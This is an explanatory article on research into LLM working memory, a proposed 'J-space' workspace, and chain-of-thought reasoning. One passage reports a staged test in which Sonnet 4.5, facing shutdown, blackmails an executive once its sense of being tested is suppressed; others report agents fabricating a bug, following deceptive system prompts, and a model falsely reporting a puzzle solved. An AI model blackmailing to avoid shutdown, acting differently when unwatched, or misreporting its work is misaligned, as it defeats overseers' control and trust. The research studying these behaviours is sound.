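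In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was already likely to produce next, to avoid simply blocking its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Anthropic describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, which is an overstatement because the test removed only ten vectors per position, and only in part of the stack.

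The model also did much better on math word problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace some of what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

### How much it holds

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors contributed more than random directions would. Together they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activation. The count of 25 is far above Cowan's estimate of about four chunks in human working memory, but many of the vectors stand for the same idea. After the model had read just the word "shark", for example, they included vectors for "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

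To count separate ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The model was apparently representing the category rather than remembering the list. When a list switched from animals to colours, colour words displaced most of the animals almost at once.

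The model could hold two concepts at the same position, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the drop in performance as moderate. Baddeley and Hitch's experiment with digits had a similar result in people.

### Signs of self-monitoring

Most words the lens finds are about the task, such as an animal or a number, but a few seem to be about the model's own behaviour. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues established which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then started its answer with the other one. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" ranked high in the lens. This signal was much weaker in the base model, which had no post-training, and also when the supplied answer was only factually wrong.

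In 88 per cent of cases, the model nevertheless went on to argue for the option it had not preferred. When the supplied answer was factually wrong or gave someone else an implausible preference, it nearly always corrected itself or ended its turn. If "BUT" does register a conflict with the model's preferences, then in Nelson and Narens's terms the 88 per cent are cases of monitoring without control.

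In another test, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept appeared in the lens anyway. Across 40 concepts, "damn" also appeared in 82 per cent of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93 per cent, compared with 30 and 17 per cent in the base model. None of these words appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but acknowledge that the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. The two are hard to separate in their data because the model failed in nearly every trial.

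They also used the lens to look for assessments that a model leaves out of its reply. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the vectors for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

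Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, questions this result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. Removing the vectors may simply have stopped the model from writing that the scenario was a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. In that case, the blackmail would depend partly on the written reasoning, and the result would be weaker evidence about silent recognition.

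### Changing silent reasoning by training reports

If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for reports, training it to report different things should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through about ten thousand tasks and added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. The model wrote a reflection on each case, using principles from Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude that were included in the prompt. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same reflections without the principles in the prompt. They did not train it on the actions it should take in the tasks.

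In later tests, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one, it was placed in transcripts where an agent had fabricated a software bug, and it had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. In another, a system prompt told the model to deceive users, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens before the model began writing.

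Removing the vectors for such words raised the scores again, to 0.22 for fabrication and 0.23 for deception. The same edit left the untrained model's fabrication score at 0.25 but raised its deception score to 0.48, so part of the deception effect was not specific to the training. Nanda liked the method but considered it weak evidence for the main claims, since other theories of how language models work could have motivated the same experiment.

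### Limits and disagreements

The lens can name only concepts that can be written as a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The list also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe several different thoughts. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens finds little that makes sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether there is nothing to find or the method fails there. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

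Dehaene and Naccache consider the work a landmark. They think a conscious machine would need two properties, global availability and self-monitoring. Global availability means that the system can select information and use it flexibly, and they think the J-space provides this. Self-monitoring means that the system gathers information about itself, including its errors and the limits of its knowledge. They see only preliminary signs of this in the model, and suggest testing whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence.

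Dehaene and Naccache found no evidence of ignition in the study's first draft. Gurnee and colleagues responded by blending the input vectors for two countries in gradually changing proportions. Activations in the early layers followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, where coherent J-space content begins, activations settled close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This resembles ignition, though Dehaene and Naccache still say that full ignition has not been demonstrated.

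Activity in the brain's workspace also circulates and sustains itself, whereas a forward pass runs once from bottom to top. Dehaene and Naccache allow that successive layers may partly substitute for these loops, and that a model also forms a loop by reading the tokens it has written. Their commentary followed several exchanges with the Anthropic team and prompted new experiments. In one, the model had to avoid naming an implied concept, such as France in a passage about croissants and the Louvre. Removing the concept from the lower J-space layers made the model fail about five times as often, although it could still name the concept when asked. The model therefore seems to use the J-space to hold back a likely answer as well as to produce one.

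Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, accept in their commentary that some representations are available for both report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single workspace. The representations could become available through unrelated mechanisms, and might look alike only because the lens selects directions that affect many outputs. Global workspace theory also describes separate modules that the workspace connects, and Gurnee and colleagues did not find any. If the model's real workspace contains concepts that the lens can't name, estimates of its capacity will be too low.

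In an independent check, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the model had moderate success in holding concepts on request. Experiments on multilingual prompts also replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

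The results for questions with an unstated intermediate step were ambiguous. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suggests that some of the questions were too easy, because a model might reach "Paris" by adding a general direction for French things to one for capital cities, without first identifying France. He still finds the evidence for some kind of working memory in Claude compelling, but expects that some details won't hold in other models.

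His team also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, crossword clues or gibberish. Early tests suggest that these tokens help the model work out the context. If that holds up, it might be evidence of monitoring, with a signal of the model's own uncertainty affecting how it processes text. But the tokens could equally represent that the text is unclear.

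### What this means for introspection

If these results are right, a model can report only a small part of what it computes. The figure of 10 per cent measures variance in the activations rather than the amount of processing, so it doesn't mean that a model can describe a tenth of what it does. The line-length experiment is a clear example of processing outside the J-space. While the model wrote, it used the length to decide where to break the line, but no number appeared in the lens. The number entered the J-space only when the model was asked about the length.

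An accurate answer to such a question may therefore describe a representation that the question created. Gertler raised the same difficulty about beliefs. Correctly giving the length of a line does not show that a model can observe the computation that led it to end the line.

When an injected concept reaches the J-space and the model names it, the report can meet two of Lindsey's criteria for introspection. It can satisfy grounding because it depends on an internal state, and internality because it need not pass through text the model has sampled. But a vector for lightning represents lightning, not the fact that the model is thinking about it. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "thinking" alongside the concept, but they say this was not the norm. They leave open whether the J-space contains second-order representations or just information about the world in a form the model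 can easily put into words.

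## Working memory across a long text or conversation

A conversation takes thousands of forward passes. Each pass leaves the next one a new token, along with keys and values that attention can read later. In GPT-3, the keys and values come to about 2.4 million numbers per token, whereas the token is one choice from about 50,000.

The model can also use a written result at an earlier layer than one stored only in its keys and values. A layer can read only the keys and values that the same layer computed at earlier positions. If GPT-3 reached an intermediate result in layer 60, later passes could read it only from layer 61 onwards, leaving 36 of its 96 layers to work on it, whereas the next pass would have a written result from the first layer.

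The keys and values depend only on the weights and the text so far. If the software deletes them and runs the same model over the same text, it gets the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences. A model that rereads a conversation therefore has the same stored information as one that has just taken part in it.

A model can fail to use information that is in its context window. Storage fails if the information is missing from the activations. Retrieval fails if the activations contain the information but something else determines the answer. Updating fails if the model can't combine a series of changes into the current state.

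### Keeping an unspoken choice fixed

People can think of a number, keep it to themselves and answer questions about it consistently. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tried this on 17 models. The conversation began with a request to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, followed by a reply from the model's side that it had done so. The researchers then asked whether the number was, say, 4. They asked about each number in 200 separate conversations. If a model holds one number and answers honestly, its rates of saying "yes" must add up to one, whichever numbers it prefers:

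P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Most of the models said "no" to almost everything, so their totals were below 0.05. Huang and colleagues suggest that they were basing their answers on the odds that any single guess is right. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, did not reliably do better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.64, o3-mini about 0.2 and o4-mini 0.03.

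One version of GPT-4o's total of 1.085 is not good evidence that it had secretly chosen a number. It said "yes" to 7 in about 60 per cent of trials, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. The conversations were identical up to the question, so the stored keys and values were too, and a choice held in them would have been the same number every time. The total also rose to 2.18 when the model had three numbers to choose from and fell to zero when it had thirty.

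In another game, the model had to choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight or hardness with those of other objects. A run failed once no object in the set could fit all the answers. GPT-4o mini failed in all 200 runs, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o failed in 173. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still failed in 145 runs. An average of one inconsistent answer in every 200 would spoil about 70 per cent of 250-question runs, so ordinary slips could explain much of the result.

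The last task was adapted from a magician's routine. The model thinks of four numbers, then follows instructions to repeat, move and discard them, setting one aside partway through. If it follows them correctly, the last number left equals the one it set aside. Without writing out its reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B gave matching numbers in 39 of 150 trials, and most other models did so in fewer than ten. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 and o3-mini in 145, but o4-mini succeeded in only 54. Huang and colleagues attribute these gains to the chain of thought, where a model can write the numbers down. The scoring was lenient, because a model could also pass by guessing the same number twice.

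These tests can't distinguish a model that loses its choice from one that never makes one. The second seems more likely in the number game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work out 3² − 2 in the J-space while copying an unrelated sentence, so some models can carry unspoken content while they write. But the prompt determined that content, and the model could work it out again at any position, whereas nothing in the text of the number game determines which number to think of. Huang and colleagues tested no model released after spring 2025, so it is unknown whether newer models commit to a choice.

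### When old values compete with the latest one

Having several versions of the same information in a text causes a different problem. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier learning disrupts recall of something newer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this by giving models a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and, later, "visual art: seascape". The stream contained 3 to 400 updates for each of 46 categories, and the model then had to give the latest value for each one.

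Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates n:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log(n)

Accuracy falls about as much when the number of updates goes from 10 to 20 as when it goes from 100 to 200. In most errors at low and moderate loads, models gave an earlier value from the right category. At high loads, they increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

The length of the text does not explain the decline. When Wang and Sun kept the length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, but its accuracy dropped below 5 per cent when asked about all 46. Larger models resisted interference better, but a longer context window made no significant difference.

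Telling a model to forget the earlier values barely helped, and its errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. Models could correctly state that the answer was at the end of the stream, but doing so did not improve their recall. In Nelson and Narens's terms, they had accurate monitoring without effective control. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake question about the old values and a fake answer, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy with 150 updates to the level it normally had with 30 to 45.

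Chain of thought did not help in three of the four pairs of models that Wang and Sun compared. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, found a similar limit in a wider set of models. They asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in the same streams, and scored accuracy across all loads on a scale with a maximum of about 188. Every model did better on first values. The reasoning model o1 scored 186 for first values and only 22 for latest ones, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170, so the weakness isn't inevitable. Unlike Wang and Sun, they found that model size did not predict recall of the latest value. They suggest this was because their sample contained more models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes total size a poor guide.

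Models seldom gave any sign that their recall had failed. Chattaraj and Raj found that when models returned no value, they explicitly declined to answer in 8.6 per cent of these failures for latest values and in none for first values.

Newer models handle simple overwriting well. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts in which 256 old values preceded the current one. GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it reasoned briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

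To find out why smaller models fail, Guo and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations, to identify the current value at the position where the model answers. On trials where Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85 and 82 per cent, respectively. With shuffled labels, the figure was between 3 and 6 per cent. The current value was therefore in the activations, which suggests that the models stored it but failed to retrieve it.

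Attention seems to be part of the cause. In Qwen, old values received a larger share of attention on failed trials than on successful ones, by 19 percentage points after adjusting for length. Guo and colleagues explain how this can happen with a one-layer model. Suppose the current value has an attention score s(c), and k old values each have the score s(o). The current value then receives this share of the attention:

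share = exp(s(c)) / [exp(s(c)) + k · exp(s(o))]

If k old values each have the score s(o), the current value, with score s(c), gets more than half of the attention only if s(c) − s(o) is greater than log k. With 20 old values and a score advantage of 2, it gets 27 per cent, which is still more than any single old value gets. When Guo and colleagues redirected attention towards the current value, they corrected most of these errors in several families of models without retraining them. This is better evidence than the probe alone, since a probe can find information that a model never uses.

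### Adding up a series of changes

Sometimes no single line of the text contains the current value, because each update changes the previous total. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested this with short points problems. In one example, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3. The model has to give his final score, 12, as a single number within 16 tokens, which leaves little room to write out the steps.

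Across 18 models, accuracy was 85 per cent on one-step arithmetic but 32 per cent on problems with three to seven updates. Accuracy fell from 44 per cent with three updates to 0.8 per cent with a hundred. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, solved 56 of the 60 shorter problems. With 50 or more updates, no model solved more than 2 out of 20.

Some low scores were due to the test format. Of the 60 shorter problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14, mostly because the token limit cut off their answers. Both solved all 60 when the limit was raised to 512 tokens and the last number they wrote was counted as the answer. When Hou and colleagues asked for written steps under this larger limit, accuracy across the 18 models rose to 88 per cent, and 12 models made no mistakes.

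Most of these models can therefore do the calculation but can't do it reliably without writing it out. This looks like a failure of updating, although Hou and colleagues point out that a final answer doesn't show whether the model kept a running total. The updates only add and subtract, so their order doesn't matter, and a model could instead add up all of Leo's gains and losses at the end.

Hou and colleagues ran every model without a reasoning mode. Guo and colleagues tested newer models that reason before they answer, using a harder task. Each model read a log of 2,048 operations that moved items such as parcels between 16 slots, then had to say what a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with another nine of its responses cut off at the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received a summary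 of the final state instead of the log. Written reasoning evidently lets a model handle more updates, but there is still a limit. Guo and colleagues did not examine the internal states of these two models, so we don't know whether the errors came from retrieving an old value or from a mistake in the reasoning.

### Do human memory tests suit machines?

The best-known working-memory test applied to language models is the n-back task. A person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. In a 2-back task, the last letter of "K, T, K" is a match. The last letter of "K, T, R, K" is a lure, because the same letter appeared three places earlier instead of two.

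Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the task to 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. The measure was sensitivity, d′, which is zero for a model that can't tell matches from other letters:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.52 at n = 6. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the easy versions, but their advantage was much smaller on the hard ones. At n = 2, the models wrongly accepted 79 per cent of lures that were one place out, compared with 4 per cent of other non-matching letters. People also make most of their false alarms on lures.

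Huang and colleagues object that such tests do not measure working memory. A person has to remember the earlier letters, but a model can attend to them because they are still in the context window. A model may also have misunderstood the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) reports that weak models make errors consistent with using the wrong value of n, and that GPT-3.5 starts correctly but drifts from the task as its errors build up.

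Gong checked for this kind of drift and found that another value of n fitted the answers better in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models and n of at least 4. The reply to Huang and colleagues is that the failure is more informative because the letters remain available. The model can't have lost them, so the problem must arise when it retrieves a letter or uses it.

Gong's measurements point to the second of these. When models missed a true match, the attention heads most important for the task were usually attending to the correct letter. They attended elsewhere on only 16 per cent of misses at n = 2, and on 7 to 8 per cent at n = 3 and 4. Sharpening their attention raised d′ by just 0.05, while blurring the identity of the other letters in the model's activations raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. The other letters were therefore interfering with the decision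 even after the model had found the correct one.

This fault differs from the one Guo and colleagues found, where attention itself favoured the wrong value. The two studies used different tasks, and both faults may occur. In both studies, however, a probe recovered the correct information from the activations on trials where the model answered wrongly. At n = 2, Gong's probe correctly identified 95 per cent of the lures that the models had accepted as matches.

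The objection does rule out treating a score on these tasks as a memory span comparable to a person's, though Hou and colleagues don't claim this for theirs. Wang and Sun do treat resistance to interference as a measure of a model's working-memory capacity. They rely on the two being correlated in people, which doesn't establish that they are correlated in a language model. The tests are better evidence of how well a model can use its text than of how much it can hold in memory.

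### What written notes can repair

Notes help most when a model struggles to update values without writing them down, as the gains from written steps in Hou and colleagues' test show. They help less when a model has to choose among many old values, because a list of past states gives it even more to choose among. Results from the logs with 2,048 operations suggest that a better kind of note replaces the history with its current result. Both models answered perfectly from such summaries, but a program had written them. A model that keeps its own notes could make the same errors in the summary that it would have made in the answer.

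Another approach is to divide the work so that each call to a model has less to handle. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes a system that does this. It outperformed the best competing system by an average of 24.8 per cent across four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered research and long-text questions rather than memory alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from giving each call less to handle.

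### Explaining an earlier answer

Suppose a model recommends one of three hotels, and ten messages later the user asks why. The keys and values from the original recommendation are still available, but the model could answer without them by reading its recommendation and working out what would justify it, as any other reader could. Lindsey has tested whether models use these earlier states by writing an answer on a model's behalf and then asking the model whether it intended that answer.

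None of the memory studies asked models to explain their earlier answers, but the results give grounds to suspect that models would reconstruct their reasoning rather than recall it. In the number game, models said they had chosen a number, but their later answers gave no sign of a fixed choice. In the interference and n-back tests, the activations contained the correct information, but it did not determine the answer. Similarly, the activations could contain the reason for an earlier answer without it determining the model's explanation. A model might also cite an outdated reason, such as a budget the user had since changed.

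The software can force a model to reconstruct its reasons for an earlier answer. Some chat services remove a model's chain of thought from the context window once it has answered, so the model can't consult it later. If the user switches to another model halfway through, the new model computes its own keys and values from the transcript and has no access to the old model's activations. When asked why it chose the hotel that the old model picked, it can still answer in the first person and give a plausible reason.

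## How deliberate reasoning differs from a fast response

Reasoning models write long notes before they answer, which people often call slow thinking. The phrase comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the idea that people reach answers in two ways. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. Checking that answer shows that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents.

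### Two kinds of thinking in people

*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) distinguishes Type 1 processes, which run by themselves once triggered, from Type 2 processes, which need working memory. The distinction does not depend on speed. Type 2 thinking needs working memory because the person has to keep a supposition separate from what she believes is true. To test the ten-cent answer, she supposes that it is right, keeps that in mind and works out the total.

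Evans and Stanovich regard the other familiar contrasts, such as unconscious versus conscious or biased versus correct, as typical but not essential. A quick answer need not come from a Type 1 process, and a Type 1 answer can be correct. Both had also stopped using "System 1" and "System 2", labels that Stanovich introduced in 1999, because they wrongly suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems.

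In one dual-process account, Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which Type 2 thinking may then change. Critics doubt that these are different kinds of process. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on this account, argues that it is close to the single-process theory it opposes. *Why It Matters* (2013), another commentary, suggests that Type 2 processes can also start automatically but need working memory to finish.

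### How far the comparison extends to models

The comparison with language models works best for memory. A model that answers directly has to keep its intermediate results in its activations, while a model that reasons first can also write them in the text. The online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* takes its title from a reading of Evans and Stanovich in which deliberate thought is fast processing with working memory added. This describes a language model almost literally, because the same layers, with the same weights, produce every token of the chain of thought and the answer.

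But if the J-space is a kind of working memory, a model that answers directly can still do a little of what Evans and Stanovich call Type 2 thinking, by holding an unspoken intermediate result there within a single forward pass. A model's written reasoning can also hold far more than a person's working memory, although old values in it can interfere with new ones. And in many products the user or developer decides whether the model reasons first, so it may do so without having noticed anything doubtful about its default answer.

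Deliberate reasoning also differs from metacognition, since a model can write out many correct steps without monitoring any of them. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* separates how someone reasons, by association or by explicit rules, from what the reasoning is about. For example, counting the tie-breaks in volleyball results follows rules but is about the task, while deciding to identify the city first and then list its volleyball courts is about how to do the task.

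### Following a ball under five cups

A network with L layers can carry out a chain of roughly L dependent steps in one pass, however long the prompt is, because a step that uses the result of another must happen in a later layer. Each token the model writes feeds a result back to the first layer, so after T written tokens the chain can be about (T + 1) × L steps long.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under cup 2, and someone swaps the cups in two positions ten times:

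| Positions swapped | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 1, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball afterwards | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

To answer in one pass, a model has to work out "5" from the list of swaps before it writes anything. It could track the ball, with one layer or group of layers computing that the ball is in position 4 after the first swap and later layers using that result. A model with 96 layers may have enough layers for ten such steps, but not for a thousand.

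A quicker method groups the swaps into pairs and combines the swaps in every pair at the same time. The first two swaps together send whatever is in position 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2, and leave position 5 alone. The next two send 2 to 3, 3 to 2, 4 to 5 and 5 to 4. Combined, these results show that a ball starting in position 2 goes to 4 and then to 5, which matches the table after four swaps. Ten swaps become five combined moves, then three, two and one, so this method takes four rounds. Each extra round doubles the number of swaps it can handle, and ten rounds are enough for a thousand. But every intermediate result has to record the destinations of all five positions, because the model hasn't yet computed where the ball will be when that part of the sequence begins.

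If the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, it needs neither method. It writes "4" after the first swap. On the next pass, it looks up the last position it wrote and the next swap on the list, and writes "4" again because swapping positions 1 and 3 doesn't move the ball. Every pass does the same short lookup, so even a network with few layers could follow the ball through ten thousand swaps if it made no mistakes.

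Mistakes add up over many steps. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects an error, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. At 99.9 per cent per step, that is 99 per cent for ten swaps but only 37 per cent for a thousand. Writing removes the limit on the number of dependent steps, but the model must be reliable to get a long chain of them right.

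### What the mathematics establishes

Cups are a good test because computer scientists have studied the underlying problem for decades. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how much it writes before answering. A transformer, the kind of layered attention network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers even as the input length, n, grows.

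| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most those that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

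The circuits in the first row belong to a class called TC⁰. They consist of simple logic gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and many gates can work in parallel, but a signal passes through only a fixed number of gates in sequence before reaching the output.

A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can track the ball using one state for each cup. In 1986, David Barrington proved that working out the combined effect of rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the ball in one pass through shuffles of every length, but a transformer that writes down each position can. The argument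 needs at least five cups, because rearrangements of three or four objects have a simpler mathematical structure.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached similar conclusions for networks that round every number to a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. Without written steps, these networks can't even determine whether a long enough string contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In the proof, the network writes the output of one gate at a time, looking up that gate's inputs in the text so far.

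Li and colleagues also explain why a very short chain adds almost nothing. If the model writes only about log n tokens, the number of different chains it could write is at most a fixed power of n. A circuit could try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, instead of generating the tokens one at a time.

These results depend on several assumptions, including that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text, and their constructions use idealised attention that averages evenly over the positions it selects. Li and colleagues allow different weights for each input length. Some of the idealisation may not matter, since *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on how much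 they write. But proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. The limits also concern inputs of growing length, so they don't rule out a one-pass answer after ten swaps.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, the models were right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing one of five numbers. With written steps, they learned the task. The written steps had also given them more information during training, so the team trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in. These models still failed on the rearrangements, but did much better on addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel. The benefit on the rearrangement task therefore came from using each written result in the next step.

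This is evidence against the view that chains of thought are only for show. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) calls them "hindsight explanations". It argues, but doesn't show experimentally, that a model predicts an answer such as "Rayleigh scattering" immediately and then builds an explanation around it. This is plausible for a fact the model can recall in one pass, but it can't be true of a model that solves a problem only when it writes out the steps. Even then, a useful chain of thought may be unfaithful, because the written steps may leave out something that influenced the answer.

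### Training a model to reason

A model can write out its steps without special training, and adding "let's think step by step" to a question improves many models' answers. Reasoning models have had further training that makes their chains of thought longer and more effective. Developers could train them on worked solutions by people, but good solutions are expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs only problems and a way to mark the results.

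The model attempts the same problem several times, writing a different chain of thought each time. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests on the code the model has written, and assigns a reward r, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

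If two of eight attempts are right, each of those two scores about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The developers then adjust the weights to make tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and tokens in attempts with negative scores less likely. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the most useful problems are ones the model solves some of the time.

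In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) credit the Chinese company DeepSeek and its R1 model with showing that such training could match the performance of OpenAI's o1. Reasoning models trained this way often check their work or try another approach, and Liu and colleagues describe research linking these habits to higher accuracy. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a chain of reasoning with a mistake in it still earns full reward if the answer is right. The reward also doesn't require the steps to accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

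### The same model with reasoning on and off

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. They also compared DeepSeek's R1 with V3, a standard model built on the same base. R1 and V3 had different post-training, so written reasoning alone does not explain the difference between them.

A reasoning model usually writes far more than a standard one, which could give it an unfair advantage. Shojaee and colleagues therefore gave both versions the same total number of tokens, so that the standard model could make more attempts. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the two did about equally well. The reasoning versions did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam.

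The gap may have grown because some of the older problems were in the models' training data, where a standard model could have learned the answers. It could also have grown because reasoning helps more with harder problems, but people scored higher on the 2025 examination than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was no harder. The pass@k measure also favours the standard model in one respect, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of, say, twenty answers is correct, even though a user would still have to find the right one.

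Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could vary, to avoid problems that the models might have seen. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. They ran each model 25 times at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

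On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, both failed completely. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the reasoning version of Claude often reached the right solution early on an easy puzzle and then went on exploring wrong ones. Continuing to reason after that point wastes tokens, and it can lower accuracy if the model abandons the correct answer.

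*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a model failing when it does not reason at length before answering. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weights model, had to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct. On the next, it put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3, and it continued with illegal moves until move 63, when it reported that every disk had reached its destination. It had listed each move but not the resulting arrangement of disks. Its final message gave no indication of an error.

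Written reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. It helped much more with Hou and colleagues' points problems, where a model could write a running total, than with Wang and Sun's stream of changing values, where the model only had to pick out the latest one. Some studies of mathematics have also found that reasoning models are less accurate when they write more. This may be partly because hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors.

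### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the failures on large puzzles as a fundamental limit of current reasoning models. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less just as their accuracy collapsed, even though most were well short of their token limits. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, although they then only had to follow it.

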